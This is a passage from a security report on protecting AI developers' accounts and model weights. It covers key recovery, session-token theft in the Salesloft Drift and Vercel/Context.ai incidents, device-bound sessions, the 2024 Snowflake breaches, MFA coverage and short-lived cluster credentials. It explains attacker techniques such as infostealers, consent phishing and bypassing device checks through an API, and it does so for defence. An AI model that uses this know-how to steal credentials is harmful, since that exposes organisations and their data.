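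The same rule makes a second key essential. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and each key has a 5% chance of being lost in a year. With one key each, about 50 people a year will need the recovery process. With two, an employee needs it only if they lose the second key before replacing the first. If replacement takes a week and losses are independent, that happens about once in ten years across the whole company. The real figure will be higher because both keys can be lost together, for example in a stolen bag, but it will still be low enough for the company to handle each case as an exception. The company can then remove the "forgot password" link, which O-UNC-067 looks for, from its login page.

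Front-line support staff do not need the power to reset login methods. Diallo recommends letting them issue only a temporary access code, once a caller has proved their identity. The code expires, and the company can restrict it to certain devices and combine it with another factor, so it is of limited use to an impostor who deceives an agent. These staff should not be able to issue codes for administrators and other valuable targets. Somebody must still be able to restore a locked-out administrator's access, but this can be a few people who act in pairs and insist on seeing the administrator.

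Alerts and waiting periods protect less than they appear to. Bordjiba's victims received a truthful alert but misread it because the caller had prepared them for it. An intruder who controls the mailbox can also delete the alert, so alerts work better if they also go to the security team. A 24-hour wait before a new sign-in method becomes active would stop an attacker from turning a brief intrusion into a lasting one, if someone reviews the change during that time. It would not have stopped the intruders in Microsoft's timeline from requesting documents after 11 minutes, because they already had a session. A developer could sensibly let a new key open email at once, but not anything that can read the weights until the wait has passed and a second person has confirmed the change.

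After any account compromise, staff should compare the account's login methods with the devices the employee can physically produce, and delete any methods that don't match. If staff end sessions and change the password without this check, they may wrongly believe the incident is over.

### Lockout and accessibility

Strict recovery rules will sometimes lock out legitimate users. A researcher who loses both keys while abroad may be unable to work until they return to an office, and if the only person who can repair a failing cluster is locked out, the harm may be much greater than a lost day of work. Companies under this pressure tend to make exceptions by phone, and attackers tell urgent stories to obtain them. Companies therefore need to set up emergency access in advance, for example by keeping a sealed key in an office safe that two people must open together.

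Some checks also exclude people. A deaf employee cannot take a call-back without a relay service or a text alternative. A liveness check that requires the user to follow a moving target may be impossible for someone who is blind, and fingerprint readers do not work at all for some people. Small keys that need a firm touch are difficult for users with limited hand movement. People who cannot use a fingerprint reader can use a security key with a PIN, and those who have difficulty touching the key can hold it near a contactless reader instead.

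Employees who need a different verification method should be able to choose one at enrolment, when there is time to confirm their identity properly, and the company should record the choice on their account. If help desk agents instead waive a check whenever a caller claims to be unable to complete it, attackers will make the same claim. If agents never waive the check and offer no alternative, the burden falls mostly on disabled staff.

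## Theft of session tokens after login

An attacker can steal the session token that an application issues after login, even when the employee logs in at the genuine site with a properly enrolled security key.

### What an application issues after login

A website usually keeps its session token in a cookie, a small file that the browser stores. Programs more often use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one application access to their account in another. The program receives an access token, which it presents to read or change data, and often a refresh token, which it uses to get a new access token when the old one expires.

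Lifetimes vary widely. The examples below come from NIST, Microsoft's documentation for its Entra login service, and sample code in Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, a guide for Chrome developers.

| Token | Purpose | Typical lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Session cookie | Keeps a browser logged in | 30 days in Rubery's example of an ordinary site; NIST recommends a new login after at most 24 hours, or one hour without activity, at its middle assurance level |
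| Access token | Lets a program use an application | 60 to 90 minutes by default at Microsoft, and up to 28 hours in some sessions that Microsoft can end early |
| Refresh token | Gets new access tokens | Until 90 days pass without use, at Microsoft |

An access token's short life gives little protection if the thief also has the refresh token. Microsoft's *Security enhancements* describes exchanging old tokens for new ones as a cycle that continues in the background without a new login.

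An ordinary session token is a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. The application checks that it issued the token and that the token has not expired, but has no proof of who sent it. A security key does not provide that proof for requests after login because it signs only a single challenge, at login. Those later requests contain the token but no signature, so a session that began with a security key is as easy to copy as one that began with a password.

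### How attackers get tokens

Infostealers are malware that copies saved passwords, cookies and keys from a computer. Victims typically install one by accident with another download. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger explain in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026) that the malware can take the cookies already in the browser or wait for the victim to log in to more accounts. It sends the cookies to the attacker's server, and criminals then bundle and sell the access. A browser must be able to read its own cookies, so malware with the same rights on the computer can read them too. Ackerman and colleagues, who work on Chrome, conclude that software alone cannot reliably prevent this theft on any operating system. FIDO2 does not prevent cookie theft either, although it makes stolen passwords useless, including the kind attackers used to get into Snowflake customers' accounts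 in 2024.

A relay site captures the session token during login. Of the common ways to steal a token, FIDO2 prevents only this one, provided the account accepts no weaker login method. It does not protect tokens that leak through logs and diagnostic files, such as the browser recordings in Okta's support system.

Attackers can also get tokens by persuading a victim to approve a malicious application, which is called application-consent phishing. The attacker registers an application with a harmless name and sends the victim a link to the login provider's genuine approval page. The page lists the permissions the application requests, such as reading email. If the victim approves, the provider issues tokens to the attacker's application. This can happen even if the victim logged in with a passkey and the passkey worked correctly.

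Device code phishing, in which the victim types the attacker's code into a genuine login page, gives tokens to the attacker's program in the same way. A company can guard against malicious applications by requiring an administrator to approve each new one.

A legitimate application is also a risk, because it stores the tokens of everyone who has approved it. An attacker who breaks into its servers can steal all of those tokens at once.

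### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift, owned by Salesloft, is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many of these companies connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer records and support requests, so Drift held OAuth tokens for their Salesforce accounts.

An attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. According to Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach*, the attacker downloaded material from several repositories and added a guest user, then later entered Drift's systems in Amazon's cloud and took customers' tokens. Salesloft did not say how the attacker got into the GitHub account.

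*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export large amounts of Salesforce data, and searched it for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and Snowflake tokens. The attacker also used tokens for Drift's email feature to access a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Google, where Larsen and colleagues work, told The Hacker News (2025) that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

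Cloudflare (2025) published the most detailed account by a victim. The attacker entered its Salesforce tenant on 12 August with the Drift connection's credential. Over the next four days they listed the record types, studied how the support team handled cases, and checked how much data they could request. On 17 August they exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds and deleted the export job 24 seconds later. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

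Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, but Cloudflare did not learn it was a victim until three days later. It searched the stolen text, found 104 Cloudflare API tokens and replaced them all. It found no sign that anyone had misused them.

Cloudflare's security keys, which had kept phishers out in 2022, were not involved here because nobody logged in as an employee. Okta, which also used Drift, reports in *The Salesloft incident* (2025) that someone tried a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce tenant and failed because Okta had configured Salesforce to accept connections only from approved network addresses.

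Few companies had taken this precaution. Okta's security chief told CyberScoop that the precaution blocked the attempts, but according to the outlet, such restrictions are laborious to set up and need help from every supplier involved. The application must also offer the feature, as Salesforce does. That autumn, attackers stole tokens from another Salesforce add-on, Gainsight. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that more than 200 organisations were exposed and that the same controls protected Okta.

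### Vercel and Context.ai, April 2026

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. An intruder got into Vercel through Context.ai, a small AI company, although Vercel was not a Context.ai customer.

In June 2025 Context.ai released a consumer "AI Office Suite" whose AI agents could act in a user's other applications. Context.ai says that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, and that the company's settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access to Vercel's Google Workspace.

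In March 2026 Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, warned one customer and shut the environment down. Trend Micro traces the break-in to an infection with the Lumma infostealer around February. Neither Context.ai's statement nor Vercel's mentions the infection.

Vercel (2026) describes what happened next in this order:

1. The attacker used the access gained at Context.ai to take over the employee's Google Workspace account.
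2. The Google account gave them access to the employee's Vercel account.
3. From there they entered an internal Vercel environment.
4. They moved through its systems, then listed and decrypted customers' environment variables.

Context.ai said in its statement that the attacker appears to have used a stolen OAuth token for the first step. Neither company explains how control of the Google account gave the attacker access to the Vercel account. Either single sign-on through Google or a login link sent by email would be enough, but both are guesses.

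Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it runs, and developers often put passwords and API keys in them. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading its value back. The attacker decrypted variables that were not marked as sensitive. Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers and then a small number of additional accounts, and told them to replace any exposed credentials. Vercel confirmed with GitHub, Microsoft and others that the attacker had not tampered with its published software packages, and closed the incident on 16 October.

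Context.ai had stopped the original intrusion weeks before Vercel disclosed its own. But the attacker had already taken the tokens, and shutting down the server that stored them did not revoke them at Google. Context.ai did not realise the tokens had probably been stolen until Vercel gave it information in April. A company that finds an intruder in a system that stores tokens should therefore revoke them all immediately, even without proof of theft.

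This case is especially relevant to AI developers because their staff are likely to try new AI tools early. An agent that works across email, documents and calendars needs broad permissions to be useful. An employee who grants those permissions from a work account makes the company's security depend on the security of a start-up's servers.

### Defences, with and without malware on the device

A defence that stops a thief on another continent may do little about malware that is still running on the employee's laptop.

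| Defence | Thief with a copied token on another machine | Malware still running on the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Short sessions | Loses access when the session expires | Copies the next token too |
| New login before sensitive actions | Cannot complete the login | Waits for the employee to log in, then acts |
| Company-managed devices only | Fails wherever the application checks the device | Passes, because the laptop is managed |
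| Token bound to a key on the device | Loses access within minutes, or at once | Can use the key, but only from that laptop |
| Shared revocation signals | Loses access once someone detects the theft | Takes the new session after the next login |

A token stolen at a random moment in a 24-hour session will work for another 12 hours on average. Cutting the session to one hour reduces that to 30 minutes, which is still far longer than the attacker needed to export Cloudflare's support cases. Short sessions are more useful against criminals who sell stolen tokens in bulk, because many of the tokens will expire before a buyer tries them.

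Requiring a fresh touch of a security key before each sensitive action protects better than shortening the session, because the thief cannot supply the touch however quickly they work. This requirement does not help with connections such as Drift's, which run with nobody present to touch the key.

Checks on the device or network must apply to every use of a token. In 2023, an intruder at BeyondTrust got around a device rule by switching to Okta's API. Okta checks a user's network address at login, but not when an application later uses a refresh token. A thief could therefore renew access from an address where Okta would refuse a login, unless the application checks the address itself, as Salesforce did for Okta.

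### Binding a browser session to a device

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) is a protocol that makes a copied cookie expire quickly and prevents the thief from renewing it. Google designed it with help from Microsoft, and W3C is developing it as a web standard.

1. The employee logs in as usual. The site's response includes a session cookie and an invitation to bind the session, with a random challenge.
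2. The browser has the laptop's security chip create a key pair for this session. The private key cannot leave the chip.
3. The browser signs the challenge with the private key and returns the signature with the public key.
4. The site checks the signature, stores the public key with the session and issues a second cookie that lasts only a few minutes. Pages that need a login now require this cookie.
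5. When the short-lived cookie expires, the browser pauses the employee's next request and asks the site for a new one.
6. The site replies with a fresh challenge, which the browser signs with the same private key.
7. The site checks the signature and issues a new cookie. The browser then sends the paused request.

The employee doesn't have to touch anything. That is the main difference from WebAuthn, which W3C designed for logins that the user knowingly approves.

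An infostealer can still copy both cookies. If the short-lived one lasts ten minutes, as in Rubery's example, a thief has an average of five minutes of access before the site requires a signature they cannot produce. Helme, a developer who has written several guides to DBSC, suggests a lifetime of three to five minutes. A prepared attacker could sometimes still use the cookies in that time, but they would be almost worthless to resell.

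W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025) says that DBSC does not stop malware on the device from using the session, since the malware can probably request signatures from the chip as the browser does. But DBSC forces the attacker to work from the victim's laptop, where security software is more likely to detect the attack. Malware that was there before the login can bind the session to a key the attacker controls, which lets the attacker use the session from another device. Staff should therefore clean or replace an infected laptop before its owner logs in again.

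DBSC does not stop a relay either, because the fake site's server logs in, receives the invitation in step 1, and can bind the session to the attacker's key. A company needs FIDO2 to protect the login and DBSC to protect the session that follows.

Single sign-on creates a further gap because an identity provider that already recognises the browser often opens another application without asking for any proof. Malware on the laptop could briefly use this to start a new session at that application and bind it to a key that the malware can take off the laptop. W3C's draft addresses this by letting the application require the key already bound to the session at the identity provider. Ackerman and colleagues still listed this feature as under development in April 2026.

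Sites can also lose the protection without noticing. Helme's team added DBSC to Report URI, a web monitoring service, and found that another request arriving just after login could overwrite the record of the new key. The site then treated the browser as if it did not support DBSC and accepted the ordinary cookie. Its logs showed successful registrations and no errors. Developers who rely on DBSC should test it by copying a cookie to another computer and confirming that it stops working.

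Google says that it has seen a significant reduction in session theft among protected sessions, but has published no figures.

### Browser support in late 2026

Chrome first offered DBSC on Windows in version 145, and Google announced general availability with version 146 in April 2026. Support on macOS began with version 147, but Google is rolling it out gradually. Helme found that his Mac was in a control group with the feature switched off.

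On 3 October 2026 Corbado, which sells login software, listed Microsoft Edge as supporting Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) from version 147. Apple had announced no plans to support DBSC in Safari, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had taken a negative position on it. Chrome did not support it on Linux, Android or iOS, so DBSC does not protect engineers who work on Linux computers.

The website must also support DBSC. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced on 28 May that DBSC was on by default for Google Workspace users in Chrome on Windows. Okta took part in Google's trials. Other browsers and sites fall back to ordinary cookies, which avoids lockouts but leaves the session open to theft. A company can rule out this fallback for its most valuable applications by refusing any session that is not bound to a device.

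### Binding tokens between programs

DBSC applies to browser cookies, so it could not have protected the tokens that Drift and Context.ai stored on their servers. Two other methods bind OAuth tokens to the program that requested them. With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the program uses a private key to sign a short statement for each request, naming the address it is contacting. With mutual TLS, the program uses a client certificate, much as a smart card does at login. In both cases, the receiving application rejects a token that arrives without proof of the matching key.

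Okta supports DPoP in its own products and argues that either method would stop an attacker from replaying tokens stolen from a supplier. Whether they would depends on where the supplier keeps the private key. If Drift had stored it beside the tokens, the attacker could have taken both. If the key had been in separate hardware, the attacker would have had to work from inside Drift's systems for as long as the theft lasted. Neither method protects against a malicious application that the user has approved, because that application has its own valid key.

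### Sharing news of a compromise

When a company disables an account at its identity provider, the account's sessions at other applications may continue. The Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation standard, gives providers a common way to notify each other. The identity provider can report that an account is compromised, and each connected application can then end the account's sessions and cancel its tokens. Microsoft's 28-hour access tokens rely on a similar arrangement, in which an application can learn that an account has changed and refuse a token before it expires.

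Okta now expects the suppliers of its critical software to support shared signals, but wrote in November 2025 that some suppliers still lacked controls it considers essential. An application that doesn't receive these signals will accept a stolen token until it expires.

Faster signals would have helped Cloudflare little in August 2025. The attacker finished the export on 17 August, three days before Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens. Stopping a theft that takes less than four minutes requires a limit that applies before anyone notices, such as a cap on how much data one connection can export.

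## Accounts without multi-factor authentication: the 2024 Snowflake customer breaches

In spring 2024, a criminal group copied databases belonging to Snowflake customers. Old passwords still worked and the accounts required no other authentication, so the group did not need session tokens, fake login pages or phone calls.

Snowflake runs a cloud data warehouse, a service where companies store and search large databases. Each customer has its own tenant and manages its own users. At the time of the breaches, each customer also chose whether those users needed MFA.

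### Old passwords and bulk exports

Mandiant, an incident response firm owned by Google, calls the group UNC5537 and says it was motivated by money. TechTarget reports that the campaign began by 14 April 2024. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) traces most of the passwords to infostealers on the work or home computers of customers' employees and contractors. In several cases, the infected computer belonged to a contractor who also used it for gaming and pirated software. A contractor's laptop may hold logins for several companies, and none of their security teams can see what is running on it.

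According to SiliconANGLE (2024), Mandiant found that the affected customers had not changed the stolen passwords, turned on MFA or limited the network addresses from which users could log in. Any one of these measures would normally have kept out someone who had only a stolen password.

Mandiant found that at least 79.7% of the accounts the group used had previously leaked credentials, according to The Stack. The oldest credentials came from an infection in November 2020, so that password still worked almost three and a half years later. The group may have used leaked passwords for the other fifth of the accounts too, since investigators can recognise a leaked password only if they have seen the collection it leaked in.

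Once logged in, the attackers used a custom program to survey the tenant, checking which tables an account could read before they took anything (Mandiant, 2024). They then exported data in bulk with the database's own copying command, according to *Threat landscape*, an online guide to Snowflake security. The survey left traces in the customers' logs because the compromised accounts suddenly opened far more tables than usual. Mandiant advises comparing each account's activity with its own average, since a busy service account's normal traffic can hide an intruder's searches. An alert based on this comparison might have caught the attackers before they finished exporting.

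Snowflake and Mandiant notified about 165 organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted* describes them as potentially exposed, though some headlines called all of them victims. *Threat landscape* lists AT&T, Ticketmaster, Santander, LendingTree, Advance Auto Parts, Neiman Marcus and Bausch Health as confirmed victims. The group tried to extort many of the companies directly and offered their data for sale. The Cloud Security Alliance puts the group's gains at more than $2 million.

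Mandiant saw nothing particularly novel or sophisticated in the group's methods, so the campaign was well within the abilities of the opportunistic professionals SL2 is meant to stop.

### Was Snowflake itself breached?

Because so many of the victims were Snowflake customers, many people suspected a flaw in Snowflake itself. The cybersecurity firm Hudson Rock claimed in a post that the attacker had stolen customer data after getting into a Snowflake employee's account. Snowflake disputed this, and Hudson Rock deleted the post. According to The Stack, Hudson Rock suggested in a later post that Snowflake had threatened legal action, so the deletion is weak evidence that the claim was false.

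The investigators' findings are better evidence. In a joint statement on 2 June 2024, Snowflake, Mandiant and CrowdStrike said they had found no sign that a vulnerability, misconfiguration or breach of Snowflake's platform had caused the thefts, or that the attackers had used the credentials of current or former Snowflake staff. Mandiant and CrowdStrike had confirmed this by the time they completed their investigations in July. Mandiant traced every incident it handled to a customer's own credentials. Some of those customers had hired Mandiant themselves and would have had good reason to welcome proof that Snowflake was at fault.

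The pattern of the attacks also fits attackers logging in with customers' passwords rather than breaching Snowflake's platform. An attacker with access to the platform itself would not have needed a separate password for each customer or had to focus on users without MFA.

Snowflake did find that an attacker had entered demonstration accounts belonging to a former employee. The accounts held no sensitive data and had no connection to Snowflake's production or corporate systems. Those systems required MFA and a login through Okta. The demonstration accounts required neither, and the breached customer accounts also lacked MFA.

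### Who should have required MFA

Cloud providers usually take responsibility for protecting the platform and leave customers to decide who can log in and how. On this view, the breaches were the customers' fault, because they could have turned on MFA or restricted which network addresses could log in, and did neither.

ThreatDown's *Snowflake "breach" looks like 165 individual incidents* argues that MFA should have been mandatory, not left to the customer. Snowflake's own timeline supports this criticism, because the company did not announce a policy that let administrators require MFA for every user in a tenant until 9 July 2024, after the thefts. Before then, administrators could urge colleagues to enrol but did not have this policy to make them.

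A provider that requires MFA will break some existing logins. Programs that log in with a password cannot answer a prompt, and older reporting tools may have no way to ask for a second factor. These problems are good reasons for a transition period and separate rules for programs, but weaker reasons to leave MFA off by default for people, because by turning it on the provider can protect thousands of customers, including those that have nobody checking the settings.

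### What Snowflake has made mandatory

Snowflake turned MFA on by default for human users in new tenants from October 2024. That December, it promised to block all password-only logins by November 2025. It later moved the deadline to August 2026, and then to October 2026 after customers complained that the timetable was too complicated. Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* sets out the revised stages.

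| Planned period | Users affected | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to January 2026 | Everyone who logs in to Snowflake's web interface with a password | Must use MFA there |
| May to July 2026 | New users | People must use MFA in every tool; programs cannot have passwords |
| August to October 2026 | All remaining users | The same rules apply to existing people and programs |

The first stage left a large gap because users who had to use MFA on the website could still open the same data from a separate reporting tool with only a password. An attacker with that password could do the same. For existing users, the gap stayed open until the last stage.

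On this schedule, password-only logins should have ended about two and a half years after the campaign began, but some probably remain. The rules exempt trial accounts and "reader" accounts. Snowflake's *Strong Authentication Hub (Preview)* (2026) describes a tool that finds noncompliant users but also lets customers extend their deadlines. In March 2026, Snowflake's *The New Strong Authentication Hub* (2026) still said that password-only login "may be appropriate for certain use cases".

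The MFA requirement does not specify phishing-resistant methods. Snowflake added support for passkeys and authenticator apps in May 2025 (Snowflake, 2025). Either would have stopped UNC5537 from logging in with old passwords alone, but only passkeys also resist a relay attack. Mandiant's advice obscures this difference by listing mobile authenticator apps alongside hardware keys as resistant to relays.

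### Why 99% coverage is not enough

Many companies that require MFA at their main login have other accounts that never pass through it. An application may still have local usernames and passwords from before the company adopted single sign-on. Engineers create test accounts for a week and forget them. Contractors may not be in the company's directory, and programs that log in automatically cannot touch a security key. Administrators also deliberately keep a local account so they can log in if the identity provider fails.

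Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts and MFA covers 99% of them, leaving 10 without it. If each of those 10 has an independent 10% chance that a criminal holds a working password for it, the chance that a criminal can open at least one is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

| Accounts | Share covered | Accounts left | Chance that at least one opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 50 | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 10 | 65% |
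| 2,000 | 99% | 20 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1 | 10% |

If a company doubles its number of accounts and keeps multi-factor authentication coverage at 99%, it has twice as many uncovered accounts and is therefore less safe. The number of uncovered accounts is more informative than the percentage.

The 10% is an assumption, and the true figure could be higher for these accounts because people rarely change the password on an account they have forgotten. The risks to the accounts are also unlikely to be independent. If five of the ten passwords are saved on the same contractor's laptop, one infection exposes all five. Such overlap makes it less likely that a criminal gets in at all, but more likely that they get into several accounts at once.

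A forgotten administrator account is much more dangerous than a forgotten test account with no data. An AI developer should therefore start with any account that can reach the weights or change the permissions on them, and then look at the systems where its staff keep credentials.

### The Claude Mythos Preview access

Accounts at outside companies that test a developer's models also escape the developer's usual controls. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered dangerously good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a limited set of organisations, including named partners such as Apple and Microsoft and about 40 others. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day Anthropic announced its plan for the limited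 release.

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's systems.

The other details come from press reports, which rely mostly on one unnamed person who gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relays that a member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and that the group used this person's credentials. Fortune (2026) adds that the group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models and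 had not used Mythos for cyberattacks.

Fortune wrote on 23 April that the group reportedly still had access. Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in or whether it had cut off the access, according to VKTR.

These reports describe use of the model, not theft of its weights. The group sent requests to a copy running on servers it did not control, so Anthropic could in principle monitor and block them. The incident still defeated the purpose of the restricted release, which was to control who could use the model.

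The comparison with Snowflake is limited because the reports do not say whether the contractor's account had MFA, and MFA might not have mattered. If the account's owner belonged to the group, that person could have passed any login check, including one with a security key. If the reports are accurate, the failure was in authorisation, because a contractor's account could open a model it was not supposed to use once somebody guessed the address. The system should have checked on every request whether the account had permission to use the model.

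### Finding and closing the gaps

An inventory has to start from the applications, because the identity provider can list only the accounts connected to it. Staff can export the user list from each system and match every entry to a current employee, a contractor or a program with a named owner. They should disable any account they cannot match. Snowflake's user records make this fairly easy, since they show when each account was created, when its password last changed and whether it has MFA.

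A list of settings can be wrong, so someone should also try to log in from outside the company's network with only a password. The test has to cover the website, the API and every connected tool. At Snowflake's customers during 2026, testing only the website would have missed the reporting tools.

Once people log in through single sign-on, the company can remove their local passwords. Programs need keys or short-lived credentials instead of passwords. The emergency account has to stay, but it should require a security key, and any use of it should alert the security team at once.

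**Network restrictions** suit programs best, because a server usually connects from a fixed address. Employees who travel can connect through the company's VPN, provided the VPN requires a security key.

Contractors should log in through the developer's identity provider, with accounts that expire when their contracts end. The developer can also supply the laptops used to access anything sensitive. Mandiant recommends reviewing the security of suppliers' devices and blocking browser synchronisation, which can copy a work password to a home computer. This probably happened at Okta in 2023.

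**Leaked passwords.** Snowflake now searches criminal markets for its customers' passwords and acts to protect the accounts. Other companies can run similar checks. Mandiant also recommends regular password changes, which NIST advises against. Regular changes would have made a password from 2020 useless in 2024, but replacing a password as soon as it turns up in a leak deals with the same problem without making everyone else choose a new one.

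Such checks miss passwords that criminals have not yet shared. If they caught four in five stolen passwords, roughly the share of accounts used by UNC5537 that had an earlier known leak, an attacker would have a 2% chance of opening each of the ten uncovered accounts in the example, instead of 10%. The chance of opening at least one would fall from 65% to about 18%, which is still too high if those accounts can reach the weights.

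## Short-lived credentials and certificates for machine learning clusters

A program that cannot answer an MFA prompt usually proves its identity with a key. Attackers cannot guess a well-made key, but anyone who copies it can use it until it expires or someone revokes it, and many keys never expire. The clusters that train and run models depend on thousands of such programs, so developers have to limit what an attacker can do with a stolen key.

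### Why human logins cannot secure a cluster

Many of the programs used to train and run models have to authenticate to storage or to each other with nobody present. A large training run may occupy thousands of machines for weeks. The researcher submits it to a scheduler, a program that shares the cluster among many users and starts each job when machines become free, which may be in the middle of the night. If a machine fails, the scheduler restarts the job elsewhere from the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. Automated pipelines build and test the software that the job runs. On an inference cluster, which answers customers' questions, new copies of the model start whenever demand rises.

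A notebook is a web page where a researcher writes code and runs it on the cluster. Anyone who can open the page can run code with the notebook's permissions. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, a warning from a security centre at the University of Texas, lists notebooks and tools for building AI workflows among the targets of a campaign run by an AI agent. According to the warning, researchers often set up such software themselves, with default settings and without telling the IT department.

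### Long-lived keys and where they end up

Engineers control remote servers through SSH (Secure Shell), a protocol that opens a command line on another machine. An ordinary SSH key is a key pair, as in FIDO2, but the private key is a file that malware can copy. Each server keeps a list of the public keys it accepts, and a key on that list works until someone removes it. Cloud keys and API tokens are secret strings that programs use in requests to a cloud provider or another service. Many have no expiry date either.

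Such keys spread easily. A researcher who pastes a cloud key into a notebook for a quick test may later save the notebook to the company's code repository, which keeps every earlier version even if the researcher deletes the key. Container images, the packages in which many clusters receive their software, can also retain deleted keys, because an image consists of layers and a file deleted in one layer is still readable in the layer beneath it. Some programs write all their settings, including keys, to a log when they crash, and usually far more people can read the log than should have the keys.

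After a few years, nobody may have a complete list of an organisation's SSH keys. In a talk on SSH access at the software company Intercom, Sheridan (2017) quoted a NIST warning that many organisations "don't even know how many SSH keys they have configured".

Developers often keep environment variables, including keys, in files named .env. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* reports that one criminal operation's storage bucket held more than 30,000 different .env filenames from 12 days in April 2026. The intrusion at Vercel that month exposed the same kind of secret. If customers' programs had requested a one-hour token each time they needed one, a copy of their environment variables would have been much less useful to an attacker.

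A leaked credential can also give an attacker more access than its owner expects. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), an attacker used an exposed access token for GitHub, a code-hosting service, to start powerful GPU machines at a victim's expense. Most likely, the token gave access to the victim's build pipeline, which had permission to create machines.

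### SSH certificates

An SSH certificate lets an engineer's security key login count on servers that have no connection to the identity provider. The company runs its own certificate authority (CA), and every server in the cluster has a copy of the CA's public key. A typical login works like this:

1. The engineer logs in at the identity provider with a security key.
2. The engineer's computer generates a new SSH key pair and sends the public key to the CA, along with the identity provider's signed statement.
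3. The CA checks the statement and looks up which roles the engineer holds. It then signs a certificate containing the public key, the names of those roles, a serial number, and a start and end time.
4. The engineer connects to a server. The computer presents the certificate and signs data from this connection with the private key.
5. The server checks both signatures, the time and the names, and opens a session if it accepts at least one of the names.

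*SSH Certificate Format* (Miller, 2026), a draft internet standard, calls these names principals. The certificate can also carry restrictions, such as a list of network addresses it works from or a single command it may run. A server that does not support one of the restrictions must reject the certificate. Some SSH software can keep the private key on a FIDO security key, and a certificate can then require a PIN or fingerprint check for each login. OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software, has supported the certificate format since 2010.

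Facebook's *Scalable and secure access with SSH*, which is undated but includes a sample certificate from January 2016, describes using certificates to control access to thousands of servers. Engineers first logged in to a bastion host, a guarded machine that was the only way into the production network. The bastion required two-factor authentication and accepted connections only from trusted networks. A background process then obtained a certificate for the engineer. The certificate and its private key stayed on the bastion because Facebook did not trust laptops to hold them.

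Facebook's example divides servers into zones. A database server accepts certificates that name the database zone and refuses those that name only the web server zone. An AI developer could likewise put its research machines, inference machines and checkpoint storage in separate zones. Engineers at Facebook often shared the administrator account on a server, but the log recorded the identity in each certificate, so investigators could still tell who had logged in.

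The bastion is also an obvious target, because an intruder who controls it while engineers are working can use all of their certificates. Keeping each private key on the engineer's own security key avoids this, but the engineer then has to touch the device for every connection, which is tedious for someone repairing 200 machines.

### Workload identity

SSH certificates still begin with a person logging in. Workload identity gives a program a credential based on where it is running and which job it belongs to, so nobody has to store a secret with the program in advance. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for such identities. In SPIRE, the main open-source software for it, the process is roughly as follows:

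1. When a machine joins the cluster, an agent program on it proves the machine's identity to a central issuer, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider or a key in the machine's security chip.
2. A training job starts on the machine and requests an identity from the agent, without presenting any secret.
3. The agent asks the operating system which process made the request, and which account and container it is running in.
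4. The agent compares the answers with rules that administrators have registered. A rule might give every container under the training account the name spiffe://ailab.example/training.
5. The job receives a certificate with that name, signed by the issuer and valid for an hour by default. The agent replaces it before it expires.

Kubernetes, which many clusters use to run containers, can put a short-lived signed token for the job's service account in a file inside the container. By default the token lasts an hour, and Kubernetes replaces it after 80% of that time. Older versions of Kubernetes also created tokens that never expire, which administrators have to find and delete.

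Cloud identity federation lets a job use its cluster-issued token to access storage outside the cluster. The job sends the token to the cloud provider, which checks it much as an application checks an ID token in single sign-on and returns temporary credentials for one role. The company has to specify which service account may take the role. If its rule checks only that the token came from the right cluster, any of the jobs there can obtain access intended for only one of them.

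Cloud providers let a program request temporary credentials from an address that only the machine it runs on can reach. If those credentials belong to the machine rather than the job, every researcher whose job runs there gets the same access. A cluster where several teams share machines therefore needs a separate identity for each job.

### How long a stolen credential works

Suppose a credential is valid for L hours and a thief copies it at a uniformly random time during that period. On average, the credential has L/2 hours left when it is stolen. The chance that it still works six hours after the theft is 1 − 6/L, or zero if L is six or less.

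| Lifetime | Average time left when stolen | Chance that it still works six hours later |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | 99.7% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 96% |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 75% |
| 8 hours | 4 hours | 25% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 0% |

Moving from a 90-day key to an 8-hour certificate reduces the average exposure by a factor of 270, but the gain in safety is smaller than that, partly because programs renew their credentials early. If Kubernetes replaces a one-hour token after 48 minutes, a thief who reads the file always gets a token with at least 12 minutes left, and on average 36.

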